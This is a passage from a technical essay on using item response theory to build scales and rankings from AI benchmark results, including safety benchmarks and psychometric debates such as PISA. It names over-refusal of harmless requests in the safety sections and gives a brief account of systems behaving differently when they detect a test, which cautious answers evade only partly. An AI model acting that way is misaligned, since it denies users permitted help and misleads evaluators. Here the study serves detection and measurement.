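Analysts can instead model the composites separately. In *Unidimensional calibrations and interpretations of composite traits for multidimensional tests*, Leucht and Miller (1992) tried a two-stage method of this kind on simulated data. The method made the estimates more robust and the scores easier to interpret, with almost no loss of fit.

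### When one order survives

In the example, the strong all-rounder beats the weak one on both sets, and would do so under any positive weights, because it is better at both skills. When one system leads on every skill, evaluators can rank the pair without knowing what the items measure. The size of the lead still depends on the items; it is 0.9 on the coding-heavy set and 0.6 on the writing-heavy set.

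Pairs in which one system leads on every skill are common when skills are strongly correlated, and become rarer as the number of skills grows. If skills were unrelated, one of two randomly chosen systems would lead on every skill half the time with two skills, but only about 6% of the time with five.

A single order also holds when every test uses the same mixture of skills. Mark Reckase, Terry Ackerman and James Carlson showed in the 1980s that items requiring several skills can form a unidimensional test if every item requires those skills in the same proportions. Testing organisations aim for something similar when they write every form of an exam to one blueprint. The coder then outscores the writer on every form, but only because the blueprint gives more weight to coding.

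Between these cases, an evaluator can report the weights for which a ranking holds. The strong all-rounder beats the writer whenever coding has more than a third of the total weight. Someone choosing a system for office work may be able to tell whether coding should count for more than a third, even without knowing the exact weights.

### Skills that cannot replace each other

The formula a·θ − d is compensatory, meaning that enough of one skill can make up for a lack of another. This suits a problem that a system can solve either by algebra or by drawing a diagram. Other tasks need both skills at once, and non-compensatory models handle them by multiplying the chances of success on each part:

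P = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

The following systems have the same average skill. The additive column uses weights of 0.5 and d = 0, and the product column uses 0 for both difficulties.

| Skills | Chance of success, additive | Chance of success, product |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 73% | 53% |
| 2, 0 | 73% | 44% |
| 4, −2 | 73% | 12% |

Under the product model, a specialist can do badly on a task that demands little of its best skill but slightly too much of its worst. Many tasks for AI agents probably work this way, since a system that can't use the necessary tools will fail however well it plans. A system that leads on every skill still ranks first, because in both models more skill never lowers the chance of success.

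In *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) studied 68 agents from the AnimalAI Olympics, a competition in which software agents search a simulated arena for a reward. Their model multiplied two skills, seeing the reward and navigating to it, because an agent needs both to succeed. They described 69 tasks by the reward's size, distance and position. If an agent found small rewards nearby but missed large ones far away, its weakness was probably navigation.

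The two skills were correlated across the agents. The best agents were good at both and the worst were bad at both, but some in the middle were noticeably better at one than the other. Burden and colleagues estimated each agent's profile from its own results and the features of the tasks, so adding an agent would not change the existing profiles, whereas adding a system to an ordinary IRT calibration can change the estimates for all the others.

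### Scales built from task demands

ADeLe (AI evaluation with Demand Levels) applies a similar idea to language models. The ADeLe Team objects to discovering skills by factor analysis, which groups tests whose scores rise and fall together across systems. If every system in the sample has a skill, or none does, it produces no differences in scores, so the analysis can't detect it. The skill may appear as a factor a year later, when some new systems have it and others don't. A narrow choice of tests can also leave skills out. The team thinks the changing population of systems and the narrow choice of tests are the main reasons studies of AI benchmarks disagree on whether there are one, two or three factors.

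ADeLe starts with 18 skills defined in advance, including reasoning, attention and knowledge of several sciences. Experts helped write a rubric for rating how much of each skill an item demands. An evaluator can then plot a system's success rate against the level of demand. The ratings don't depend on which other systems took the items, so the scale doesn't change when new systems are tested.

The team tested the method by predicting which items each of 15 language models would solve. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen solved item has a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen failed one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The average was 0.82 for new items from familiar tasks and 0.80 for items from unfamiliar tasks, so the ratings worked almost as well on unfamiliar tasks. The 15 models are now old, with OpenAI's o1 among the most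 advanced, and the team has called for a new version.

In *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, Shang, Tang and He (2026) learned the skills from data instead. Their multidimensional model predicts from a question's text which systems will solve it. On new questions from 11 benchmarks, it ranked systems more accurately than a Rasch-style model, which has to rank them in the same order on every question in a benchmark. One would expect this result if different systems do better on different questions.

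But the learned skills did not transfer well. When Shang and colleagues trained the model on one benchmark and predicted which questions each system would solve on another, the results were often close to guessing, even though the study reported the 90th percentile of its AUC values, which makes any method look better. This supports the ADeLe Team's warning that skills extracted from data depend on the tests in the sample, although the two studies used different data and measures.

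Ratings also help show what a benchmark measures. The ADeLe Team compared the skills 14 benchmarks were said to measure with the skills they did measure. The overlap was at most 40%, and it was zero for nine of them. A benchmark's name is therefore a poor guide to the weights in its mixture.

The ADeLe team found that the initial choice of skills matters little as long as analysts check how well it predicts results. But if several lists of skills predict about equally well, accurate prediction can't establish that ADeLe's 18 skills are the right ones. The profiles also don't produce a single ranking. A buyer who wants one has to decide how much weight to give each skill, as Goldstein said examiners should.

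### Is a dominant trait enough?

Defenders of a single scale can accept that systems have many skills but argue that one dominates. Wright and Mead (1979) wrote in *Investigating Fit with the Rasch Model* that people differ in many ways, but that measurement becomes possible when one dimension dominates their answers. The statistician William Stout worked out what this requires.

Stout (1988), in *A Nonparametric Multidimensional IRT Approach with Applications to Ability Estimation*, replaced local independence with a weaker condition. Let U be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Essential independence means that, among test-takers with the same θ,

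the average of |Cov(Uᵢ, Uⱼ)| over all pairs of items → 0

as the number of items grows. Cov is the covariance, which is zero when success on one item is unrelated to success on the other. If a single θ achieves this, and success on each item never becomes less likely as θ rises, the test is essentially unidimensional.

In a reading test with five questions on each passage, questions that share a passage are not locally independent, since some readers happen to know its topic. About 8% of question pairs share a passage when the test has 10 passages, and fewer than 1% do when it has 100. As passages are added, the average covariance between questions at a fixed level of reading ability shrinks towards zero, so the test measures reading despite the many small influences on it.

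Stout proved that a test is essentially unidimensional exactly when, as the test gets longer, any fixed share of its items, however chosen, is enough to recover the same trait. A mathematics test in which every tenth item is verbal does not qualify, because the verbal items alone would measure something else. A test split evenly between two skills also fails, even though its total score approaches a stable value as items are added.

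A collection of AI benchmarks has the same problem if a tenth of its items test coding and coding skill varies among systems of equal general ability. Adding more benchmarks in the same proportions does not remove the problem. The dominant trait may still be useful for ranking systems tested on the same mix of items, but it does not justify comparing a system tested on the coding items with one tested on the rest.

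Stout's result is also about very long tests, and he warned against relying on short ones. Epoch AI's index can include a system based on four benchmark scores, each of which counts as one item.

Even an essentially unidimensional test may not measure the intended trait. In Stout's example, every item is harder by the same amount for women than for men of equal ability. A one-dimensional model fits both groups perfectly and underestimates every woman's ability. He therefore called a test valid only if it is essentially unidimensional and measures the trait the tester intended. We can't establish the second condition from the answers alone.

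The theory also assumes an unlimited pool of items like those on the test. In *Behavior Domains in Theory and in Practice*, McDonald (2003) argues that this pool defines the attribute being measured, so investigators have to justify assuming it exists. A test maker can describe the passages and questions that belong in a reading test for ten-year-olds. The pool for general AI capability is much harder to describe, and its boundaries may shift whenever an index adds or retires a benchmark.

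## Do benchmarks measure one common ability?

A single scale would cause no problems if the skills that AI benchmarks test always rose and fell together. Since 2025, several research groups have tested how closely these skills are related. Nearly all found one large common dimension, and most found at least one more. They disagree about how much the extra dimensions matter, largely because they studied different systems and different kinds of data.

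### How researchers count dimensions

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most across systems, called the first component. The second component is the weighted sum that captures the most of what remains, and so on. If k benchmarks all correlate with each other at r, the first component accounts for

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

of the variance. For four benchmarks, that is 92.5% when r is 0.9 and 25% when r is 0. Random scores also produce components of unequal size, so analysts compare each component with the one of the same rank in random data. Statisticians call this check parallel analysis.

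A large first component doesn't rule out a second ability. Suppose five coding benchmarks correlate at 0.8 with each other, five writing benchmarks do the same, and each coding benchmark correlates at 0.6 with each writing benchmark. The first component explains 72% of the variance, and the second, which separates systems that are better at coding from those better at writing, explains 12%. The other eight components explain 2% each, so the second stands out.

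In factor analysis, a researcher proposes a set of abilities, or factors, and works out what correlations they would produce. If one ability explains all the correlations, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their correlations with that ability. Benchmarks that correlate with it at 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate with each other at 0.72. The more the actual correlations differ from the predicted ones, the worse the proposal fits. A common measure of misfit is the RMSEA (root mean square error of approximation), which is 0 for a perfect fit. By convention, a value below 0.06 counts as a close fit.

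Adding factors usually improves a model's fit to the data it was fitted to, even if the factors only describe noise. Researchers therefore hide some answers, fit each model to the rest, and see which model predicts the hidden answers best. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) uses this check on HarmBench, a test of whether systems refuse harmful requests. The paper fits models with one to ten dimensions and compares their predictions over five random splits, each with 20% of the answers hidden. It also estimates how strongly the factors correlate, because two factors that correlate almost perfectly are interchangeable in practice.

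### Evidence for one dominant dimension

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of the data behind Epoch's index, using benchmarks from 2023 onwards and systems with at least eight scores. The first component captured about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, so a system's score on it rises with success on almost any kind of task, from answering science questions to fixing software bugs. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) puts the first component's usual share of the variance in human intelligence tests at 40% to 60%.

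Epoch AI has also compared how systems rank on different benchmarks, and found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between two benchmarks in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 between two in different categories. If scores follow bell curves, two benchmarks rank about 20% of pairs of systems in opposite orders when their correlation is 0.79, and about 25% when it is 0.68. Switching from a maths test to a coding test would therefore reverse only slightly more pairs than switching to another maths test.

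Krakauer found even stronger agreement among 19 systems with complete scores on five benchmarks, where the first component explained 90% of the variance. The systems ranged from Llama 2, released in 2023, to o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, so they differed greatly in ability. He cites a larger study by Ilić and Gignac that found 66% among 591 systems.

Evidence from individual items is harder to interpret. *ZipBench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shortens benchmarks with a method whose theory assumes a single ability. Huang and colleagues checked this assumption on MMLU, MMLU-Pro, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, with 20 systems on each. They sorted the items by estimated difficulty and plotted each system's success rate. Every system had a high success rate on the easier items, which dropped around some difficulty threshold and stayed low on the harder ones. Stronger systems had higher thresholds.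 Huang and colleagues took this as support for a single ability.

But these curves would look much the same if the benchmarks measured two abilities instead of one. Suppose half the items at each difficulty level test maths and half test language. A maths specialist that solves 90% of the maths items and 50% of the language items has a success rate of 70% at that level, and so does an all-rounder that solves 70% of each. The plots show that systems broadly agree on which items are hard, but they can't show that systems with equal scores solve the same items. ZipBench describes each system with five numbers instead of one, which worked well across its benchmarks.

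There is also a theoretical argument for one dimension. Language models all begin by learning to predict the next word of Internet text. Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, hypothesise that this shared objective dominates performance on most benchmarks, despite later training. If so, one ability might be enough to describe the performance of AI systems, even though human abilities are more varied. The argument is plausible for systems that have had little other training, but weaker for recent ones, because developers now invest heavily in later training on particular kinds of task.

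### Smaller dimensions

The second component in Epoch AI's analysis was barely larger than random data would produce. Systems scored high on it if they were good at agent tasks, such as operating a computer, relative to their general level, and poor at vision and the hardest maths. It was named "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring systems were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest were from OpenAI. The pattern seems to persist in newer systems, judging by how GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 swapped places in Lee's scores.

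Hardy and Domingue also worked on a much larger study, *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026). It used over 4,000 entries from the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open systems on six benchmarks. The study compared six possible structures on how well they reproduced the correlations between items and how well they predicted held-out answers. It measured prediction by AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5.

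| Proposed structure | Misfit (RMSEA) | Prediction (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated abilities, one per benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general ability | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Six abilities that all depend on a general one | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Six correlated abilities | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| A general ability plus six unrelated specific ones | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| A general ability plus six correlated specific ones | 0.04 | 0.77 |

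Hardy and colleagues preferred a general ability plus six unrelated specific ones, which statisticians call a bifactor model. For an item on benchmark k, it gives the probability of success as

P = σ(a₀θ₀ + aₖθₖ − b)

where θ₀ is the general ability and θₖ is whatever else helps on that benchmark. The improvement over a single ability is real but modest. The structure in the last row of the table matched the correlations best and yet predicted held-out answers badly, which is a typical sign of fitting noise.

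A model with six unrelated abilities predicted answers as well as the bifactor model did, because answers to some of a benchmark's items predict answers to the rest well. It fitted the correlations worst, because it implies that success on one benchmark is unrelated to success on another. Both results support a general factor plus a factor specific to each benchmark.

Some pairs of items stayed correlated under all six structures, which violates local independence. Flexible structures also still fit well after the researchers randomly shuffled items among the benchmarks, so an item's benchmark accounts for only part of what the general factor leaves unexplained. Quirks of grading or prompt format that affect items on several benchmarks could produce this pattern.

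The specific abilities also respond differently to training. A tenfold increase in a system's number of parameters was associated with a rise of 1.05 units in the general factor and 0.52 in the part specific to MMLU-Pro, but no more than 0.13 in the other specific parts. Entries that used a chat template, a sign of instruction tuning, scored 1.82 higher on the part specific to IFEval, a test of following instructions. They scored 1.03 lower on the part specific to MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, though this estimate was much less reliable. Training that raises a system's score on one benchmark could therefore lower its score on another.

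A much weaker second dimension appears within MMLU. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) used 1,000 open systems' answers to all 14,042 questions to estimate two abilities for each system, one for STEM subjects (science, technology, engineering and maths) and one for the rest. The two abilities correlated at 0.965. The two-ability model predicted hidden answers better than a one-ability model, and the improvement was too consistent to be chance, but it was tiny. Across 703,696 hidden answers, it multiplied the probability assigned to the actual answer by about 1.00035 on average.

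Paquin and Jain warn that picking the top 50 systems by total MMLU score will miss 22% of the top 50 for STEM. However, any subset of questions gives a slightly different top 50. Random sets of questions as large as the STEM set changed 14.4% of the top 50, and random sets of whole subjects changed 22.4%, so ranking systems on STEM changes the top 50 no more than ranking them on randomly chosen subjects. A minority of systems do have uneven profiles. Qwen2-72B, for example, was 0.88 standard deviations better at STEM than at other subjects.

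The paper also concludes that MMLU mainly measures retrieval of facts. The evidence for this is weaker, because the nine features of question wording used to separate reasoning from retrieval explain less than 4% of the variation in difficulty.

### Does any single order exist?

Yao, Jarvis and colleagues (2025), in *JE-IRT*, reject a single scale. They fitted the two-parameter model to the answers of 112 systems on ten benchmarks, without requiring discriminations to be positive. Many of the estimated discriminations were near zero or negative, meaning that strong systems did no better than weak ones on those items, or did worse. This could be caused by a second ability or by wrong answer keys like those Truong and colleagues found.

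Yao and colleagues also report that, within single benchmarks, stronger systems often miss items that weaker ones solve. This rules out a strict order in which a stronger system solves everything a weaker one does, but item response theory doesn't require such an order. In the earlier example with 300 hard items, the weaker system solves about 115 and the stronger one misses 41 of those, or 36%, even though a single ability underlies every answer.

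Their own method gives each system a long list of numbers and uses a question's text to work out which ones matter for that question. It predicted individual answers best with 256 numbers per system, but 16 were enough to beat an earlier method that used 252 and was right 74.1% of the time. Guessing the more common result for each benchmark was right 71.1% of the time. Extra numbers can therefore help predict single answers without adding much to a comparison of overall ability.

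### Safety is separate from capability

Most of these studies looked at capabilities, but *BenchMIRT*, released by the American research institute Ai2 in September 2026, also covered safety. Ai2 collected answers from 100 systems to more than 34,000 questions from six reasoning benchmarks and ten safety benchmarks. The analysis used no information about what each benchmark was meant to measure, yet it produced two main dimensions that matched safety and general reasoning. Both reappeared each time Ai2 repeated the analysis.

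Some benchmarks measured something other than what their labels suggest. Scores on BBQ, a test of social stereotyping, correlated more with reasoning than with safety, probably because its questions require the system to keep track of who did what. WMDP tests for dangerous knowledge, for example about biological agents, and systems score higher when they fail to supply it, so better reasoners scored lower. On WildJailbreak, scores on the harmful prompts correlated with safety, while scores on the harmless ones, which test for needless refusals, correlated with reasoning.

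Even safety benchmarks seem to measure more than one trait. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested 192 systems on eight safety benchmarks in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, and ran a factor analysis on the 134 systems with complete results. One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted very badly (RMSEA 0.32). Two factors explained 69% and three explained 77%.

The study named its three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. On the first factor, systems that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, did badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, with correlations from −0.67 to −0.77. A plain average of the three benchmark scores therefore cancels much of what they measure, and a developer can raise it by making a system refuse more of everything, since two of the three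 benchmarks reward refusal.

The third factor is less certain. It rests on AdvBench and Health-ORSC, the only two of the eight benchmarks that grade answers by matching text strings. Language models grade all four benchmarks in the refusal group, and a classifier and a text-similarity score grade the two in the truthfulness group, so the three factors may partly reflect grading methods. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues consider only the finding of "at least two" abilities robust. When they predicted the answers of held-out systems, the second dimension helped about twice as much as the third and six times as much as the fourth.

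*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* argues that safety benchmarks target different harms and do not measure a common ability, so it does not validate one against another.

### Short tests and suspicious records

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also used their calibration to build a 25-item test for each of the three factors, and they checked how well the tests reproduced the full ranking of held-out systems.

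| Factor | Rank correlation, 25 selected items | Rank correlation, 25 random items |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Careful selection helped a lot with truthfulness but only slightly with the other two. Adaptive tests of about ten items ranked systems on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. By 50 items, random selection estimated the scores at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks.

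The other use was to find systems that behave differently when they detect a test. Given a system's ability, the measurement model predicts which items it should pass. A system that passes hard items and fails easy ones has an improbable record, even if its total score looks normal. The researchers instructed systems to be unusually cautious during the test, either on every item or only on some. With the threshold set to flag 10% of honest systems, the check caught over 90% of the systems that were cautious on some items but only 35% of those that were cautious on all of them, because uniform caution looks the same as higher ability. Comparing the new ability estimate with an older one caught 84% of the uniformly cautious systems.

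These systems were following an instruction, and a system trained to evade the check might be harder to catch. The method also depends on how many abilities the items measure. A system with an unusual second skill can honestly produce an improbable record, so a flag justifies investigation but does not prove deception.

Comparing answers item by item was more sensitive than comparing abilities. It correctly identified 13 of 14 systems behind commercial interfaces. It also showed that one service's results changed on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items after two months, compared with a normal rate of 2%.

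### Why the studies disagree

The correlation between benchmarks depends on the range of systems in the sample. Suppose each benchmark score is the sum of a general ability and an unrelated skill specific to that benchmark, and the specific skill has a standard deviation of 1. If the sample includes both old and new systems, so that general ability has a standard deviation of 3, any two benchmarks correlate at 0.9. If the sample includes only recent systems and general ability has a standard deviation of 1, they correlate at 0.5. With four benchmarks, the first principal component's share of the variance drops from 92.5% to 62.5%, even though the structure of the abilities is the same.

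Krakauer found a drop of almost exactly this size. The first component of scores on four benchmarks explained 92% of the variance among systems from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those from September 2024 onwards. He suggests that reasoning models have begun to specialise. A narrower range of ability among the later systems would explain the drop equally well. The samples were also small, with eight systems in the earlier group and four in the later one. With four systems there can be at most three components, so the first would explain at least a third of the variance even if the scores were random.

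Epoch AI gives the same warning about its correlations. Its data for one benchmark range from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and systems that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test. Another benchmark covers only systems released since December 2024, so their rankings can differ more from one test to another.

Principal component analysis needs a score for every system on every benchmark, but few systems have been tested on all of them. Epoch AI filled each gap with a weighted average of the scores of the five most similar systems, with more weight on the closest. A system with no vision score therefore cannot appear unusually good or bad at vision compared with those systems. This probably enlarges the first component. It could also exaggerate Claudiness, if the systems most similar to a Claude model are other Claude models. AI Cartography avoided the problem because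 every system on the leaderboard was tested on the same six benchmarks.

Studies of whole benchmarks, such as those by Epoch AI and Krakauer, tend to find a bigger first component than studies of individual items would, because a total over many items averages out whatever is peculiar to each one. If every pair of items correlates at only 0.1, two benchmarks of 100 such items each will correlate at 0.92. Studies of whole benchmarks also can't detect a division inside a benchmark, like the one between harmful and harmless prompts in WildJailbreak. Studies of items have the opposite weakness, because with as many answers as the 14 million in the MMLU audit, even a negligible second dimension will be statistically significant.

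Many entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard are fine-tuned versions or mergers of a few base systems. The 1,000 entries in the MMLU audit include only 869 distinct systems, built on 50 combinations of base family and size. If all versions of a base answered identically, the study would have only 50 independent systems, and standard errors calculated for 1,000 would be about 4.5 times too small. The effective number of independent systems is somewhere between 50 and 1,000. Families with many versions also have more influence on which dimensions appear.

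One remedy is to choose systems that answer differently. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) selected 114 systems whose patterns of right and wrong answers all correlated below 0.8 with one another. Hardy and colleagues instead kept all the entries and estimated the contributor's influence separately. Contributors accounted for about 9% of the variation in scores, more than the systems' architecture did.

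The choice of benchmarks also affects which dimensions appear. Ten of Ai2's 16 benchmarks concerned safety, so a safety dimension could easily appear among them, but it was very unlikely to appear in MMLU.

### A "deep" or a "contingent" common factor

None of this explains why the first component is so large. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability governs success at tasks that look unrelated, so raising it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work to improve, but developers improve them all together because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look about the same in either case.

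Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and this did not also make its systems exceptional at advanced maths. Developers' spending on specialised training data is further evidence for it, although they might buy such data even if its benefits spread widely. Hardy and colleagues found mixed evidence. Larger systems did better across benchmarks, as the deep explanation predicts, but the part of performance specific to IFEval depended on tuning and hardly at all on size.

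Epoch AI proposes a test that could distinguish the two explanations. Evaluators would need a benchmark of some unusual skill that developers have not trained for, with no questions leaked into training data. If scores on it still rose with general capability, that would favour the deep explanation; otherwise, the result would favour the contingent one. Outsiders don't know what the training data contain, however, so they can't be sure which skills are unusual. Benchmarks on which leading systems do badly also attract the most attention, which biases the choice of benchmark. The sample of systems should not span too many years, because even an odd task requires ordinary skills, such as understanding the instructions, at which newer systems are better.

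If benchmarks measure one common ability, a scale built on today's benchmarks should still work after developers change their priorities. But scores may rise together only because developers are improving everything at once. In that case, the scale works only while they keep doing so, and it would misplace the systems of a developer that began to specialise.

### Broad and narrow comparisons

For capabilities, the evidence supports broad comparisons between systems that are far apart in ability, even if they took different benchmarks. Suppose that specific skills have a standard deviation of 1, as in the earlier example, and that two systems each take one benchmark of known difficulty. If their general abilities differ by 3, the better system gets the higher ability estimate 98% of the time. If they differ by 0.5, this falls to 64%, or 76% if each system takes four benchmarks.

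People most often use leaderboards to compare the top few systems. When Hardy and colleagues re-ranked the Open LLM Leaderboard by the general factor, the old and new rankings correlated at 0.86, but only one of the roughly 40 systems in the original top 1% stayed there. The new ranking also adjusts for contributors and type of training, so extra dimensions account for only part of the change.

A narrow comparison is safer when both systems took the same items and those items match the intended use. Matching items to the use adds little for MMLU's STEM and non-STEM questions, where one score is adequate for nearly every system.

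Safety scores don't belong on a capability scale, even when the systems being compared are far apart in capability. A system several years ahead in reasoning may refuse more or fewer harmful requests than an older one, and its position on the general factor doesn't reliably predict which. When reporting safety results, evaluators should at least separate refusals of harmful requests from refusals of harmless ones.

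## Do ability estimates hold when the items change?

The evidence for a common ability comes mostly from correlations between benchmarks. A more direct test of invariance is to score the same people or systems on two different sets of items and compare the ability estimates. Psychometricians have run this test on school exams for decades, and AI researchers run a version of it whenever they shorten a benchmark.

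### School tests on which IRT made little difference

In 1998 the psychometrician Xitao Fan compared IRT with classical test theory, the older approach, which measures a person's ability by the share of items they get right and an item's difficulty by the share of people who get it right. *An empirical comparison of Item Response Theory and Classical Test Theory* (Progar and Sočan, 2008) reports that Fan's ability estimates from the two methods correlated above 0.96 and the difficulty estimates above 0.90. The IRT item parameters were no more invariant than the classical ones.

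Progar and Sočan repeated the comparison with data from TIMSS, an international study of mathematics and science that tested third- and fourth-graders in 1994 and 1995. About 3,900 pupils from six European countries had answered 39 maths items, and a similar number had answered 37 science items. From each pool of items, Progar and Sočan built two 12-item tests, one by classical criteria and one by IRT criteria. They correlated the pupils' results on each short test with their results on the whole pool.

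| Short test | Correlation with pool, percentage correct | Correlation with pool, IRT ability |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, classical selection | 0.942 | 0.943 |
| Maths, IRT selection | 0.908 | 0.921 |
| Science, classical selection | 0.870 | 0.883 |
| Science, IRT selection | 0.857 | 0.869 |

IRT did better every time, but never by more than 0.013.

The design made a larger difference between the methods unlikely. All the pupils in a subject answered the same items, so their percentages already ranked them fairly. The short tests also shared their items with the pool, which raises the correlations for both methods. Given the reliabilities Progar and Sočan report, two maths tests of these lengths with no items in common would correlate at only about 0.86, even if both measured exactly the same ability.

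A correlation also doesn't change when every score shifts by the same amount. If a short test is harder than the pool and every pupil's score falls by about 20 percentage points, the correlation can still be close to 1. The correlations in the table therefore can't show how well IRT corrects for differences in difficulty.

In the comparison of school grades, the maths items' difficulties in the two grades correlated at 0.946 by the classical method and 0.953 by IRT. But the older pupils solved the average item 16 percentage points more often, so the classical difficulties had changed a great deal. The IRT difficulties had also shifted, because each calibration had its own zero point. Linking the scales, a step that classical test theory lacks, removed nearly all of that shift.

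Model fit also mattered. The maths items came reasonably close to measuring one ability, and their discriminations correlated between the grades at 0.930 for IRT and 0.894 for the classical method. The science items covered more varied content and fitted the model badly, and for them the classical correlation was higher, at 0.770 against 0.698 for IRT. This supports Lord and Hambleton's view that invariance holds only as far as the model fits. Ability estimates in science were more stable than the poor fit would suggest, and Progar and Sočan suspect that the prior distribution was pulling them together.

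### The dispute over PISA

Item choice caused a much bigger argument over PISA, the OECD's survey of 15-year-olds, which uses IRT to compare pupils who took different booklets. Stewart (2013), in *Is Pisa fundamentally flawed?*, reported the objections of Svend Kreiner, a Copenhagen statistician and former student of Rasch. The 2006 survey had 28 reading items. About half the pupils saw none of them, 40% saw 14, and 10% saw all 28. Kreiner divided the items into PISA's own groups, left out eight that the OECD had dropped in some countries, and ranked the 56 countries on each group separately.

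| Country | Best reading rank | Worst reading rank |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 2 | 25 |
| Denmark | 5 | 37 |
| Japan | 8 | 40 |
| United Kingdom | 14 | 30 |

Kreiner called the rankings "useless". Ray Adams, a technical adviser to the OECD, had criticized an earlier version of the analysis, arguing that it relied on small groups of items selected to show the most variation. Kreiner responded by using PISA's own groups of items.

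Andreas Schleicher of the OECD replied in *Attacks on Pisa are entirely unjustified* (Tes, 2013) that Kreiner and his co-author, Karl Bang Christensen, had used one of 13 booklets and, in some countries, as few as 250 of at least 4,000 pupils. He also thought it absurd to expect items to behave identically everywhere, since countries stress different topics. In his view, this is why a test needs a wide pool of items.

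Some of the movement in Kreiner's ranks must be sampling noise. Pupils' PISA scores have a standard deviation of about 100, so the average of 250 pupils has a standard error of about 6 points, against 1.6 for 4,000 pupils, if we ignore that PISA samples whole schools. But noise would not explain his other finding, that no two reading items worked in the same way across all the countries.

In *Pisa protestations ring hollow*, Kreiner (2013) replied that Schleicher had conceded the argument, because the Rasch model requires the uniformity that Schleicher called nonsense. He added that PISA tested its model on a random sample of 15,000 pupils, half of whom had seen no reading items.

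Before the OECD's 2006 PISA survey, countries rated the proposed science items by priority. Adams, Berezner and Jakubowski (2010), in *Analysis of PISA 2006 Preferred Items Ranking Using the Percent-Correct Method*, used those ratings to rank the countries again on each country's preferred items, together with 22 items from earlier surveys. When each country was ranked on its own preferred items, 43 of the 47 stayed within three places of their rank on all 103 items. Macao rose by seven places and Lithuania by six. Without the 22 older items, the sets were smaller and some moves were larger. France fell from 25th to 33rd, and Sweden, which had given top priority to only five items, fell from 21st to 30th.

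This was a mild test because the experts chose items they considered important, not necessarily those their pupils did best on. The OECD's *Annex A6. Are PISA reading scores comparable across countries and languages?* describes a harsher test for 2018, in which analysts scored each country on the 77 of 115 science items that favoured it most. The gains were small compared with the differences across all countries, and smaller still when the analysts chose only from items whose parameters PISA treats as the same in every country.

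I think the two sides' results are compatible, because a small change in a score can be a large change in rank.

If the scores of 56 countries follow a bell curve, most are close to the middle, so a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation moves an average country by about six places but barely affects the rank of the top country. PISA's averages can therefore separate strong countries from weak ones, while the order in the middle depends on the items. The OECD publishes a range of ranks for each country. In 2009 it placed the United Kingdom between 19th and 27th in reading.

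FFT Education Datalab's *Is PISA fundamentally flawed because of the scaling methodology used?* (2019) tests the measurement model instead of the items. Its author reproduced the 2015 scores, then gave some questions more weight, changed their difficulties, and stopped counting questions that pupils never reached as wrong. Most of the resulting country averages correlated with the originals at about 0.99. With 35 countries, a correlation that high still allows those in the middle of the table to move by about two places, typically. The result is reassuring about the scaling, but it doesn't address Kreiner's finding that ranks moved when the items changed.

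### Three targets for a shortened benchmark

Researchers may use a short AI benchmark to estimate a system's ability, the percentage it would have scored on the full benchmark, or its rank among other systems. Papers often treat success at estimating one of these as success at estimating all three.

On a benchmark whose items all have difficulty 0, a system of ability 4 scores 98.2% and one of ability 5 scores 99.3%. Confusing the two is a large error in ability but changes the percentage by only about 1 point. For a system near 50%, an ability error of 0.1 changes the percentage by 2.5 points. Errors in rank depend on how many other systems have similar abilities.

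*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* mainly examines how well a small set of items can recover the ability estimated from a full benchmark. Its method, ATLAS, picks each item at random from the five most informative ones left. It stops when the standard error is small enough, but gives every system at least 30 items and at most 500. The researchers calibrated five benchmarks on 90% of a pool of more than 3,000 language models and tested the method on the other 10%. On HellaSwag, a common-sense benchmark, ability estimates from 41 items differed by 0.157 on average from those based on all 5,600. On TruthfulQA, the average difference was 0.064 with 48 items.

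These results are good evidence of invariance within a benchmark, because different systems answered different items and their ability estimates were still close to those from the full benchmark. But the researchers had made agreement more likely by first removing items whose results correlated below 0.1 with the total score, and by using the same calibration for both estimates.

An ability estimate also predicts the percentage score on the full set of items, which is the average chance of success across them. The paper reports that these predictions closely matched the actual scores on all five benchmarks.

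Ranks are harder to preserve. If the abilities of 3,000 systems follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, an error of 0.157 moves a system in the middle by about 190 places and a system two standard deviations above the average by about 25.

The paper reports that between 23% and 31% of systems moved by more than ten places when ranked by ability instead of accuracy. These moves reflect a difference between the two targets, so they would remain even if the short test were perfect. The difference is also small, since ten places in the middle of a list of 3,000 correspond to less than 0.01 standard deviations.

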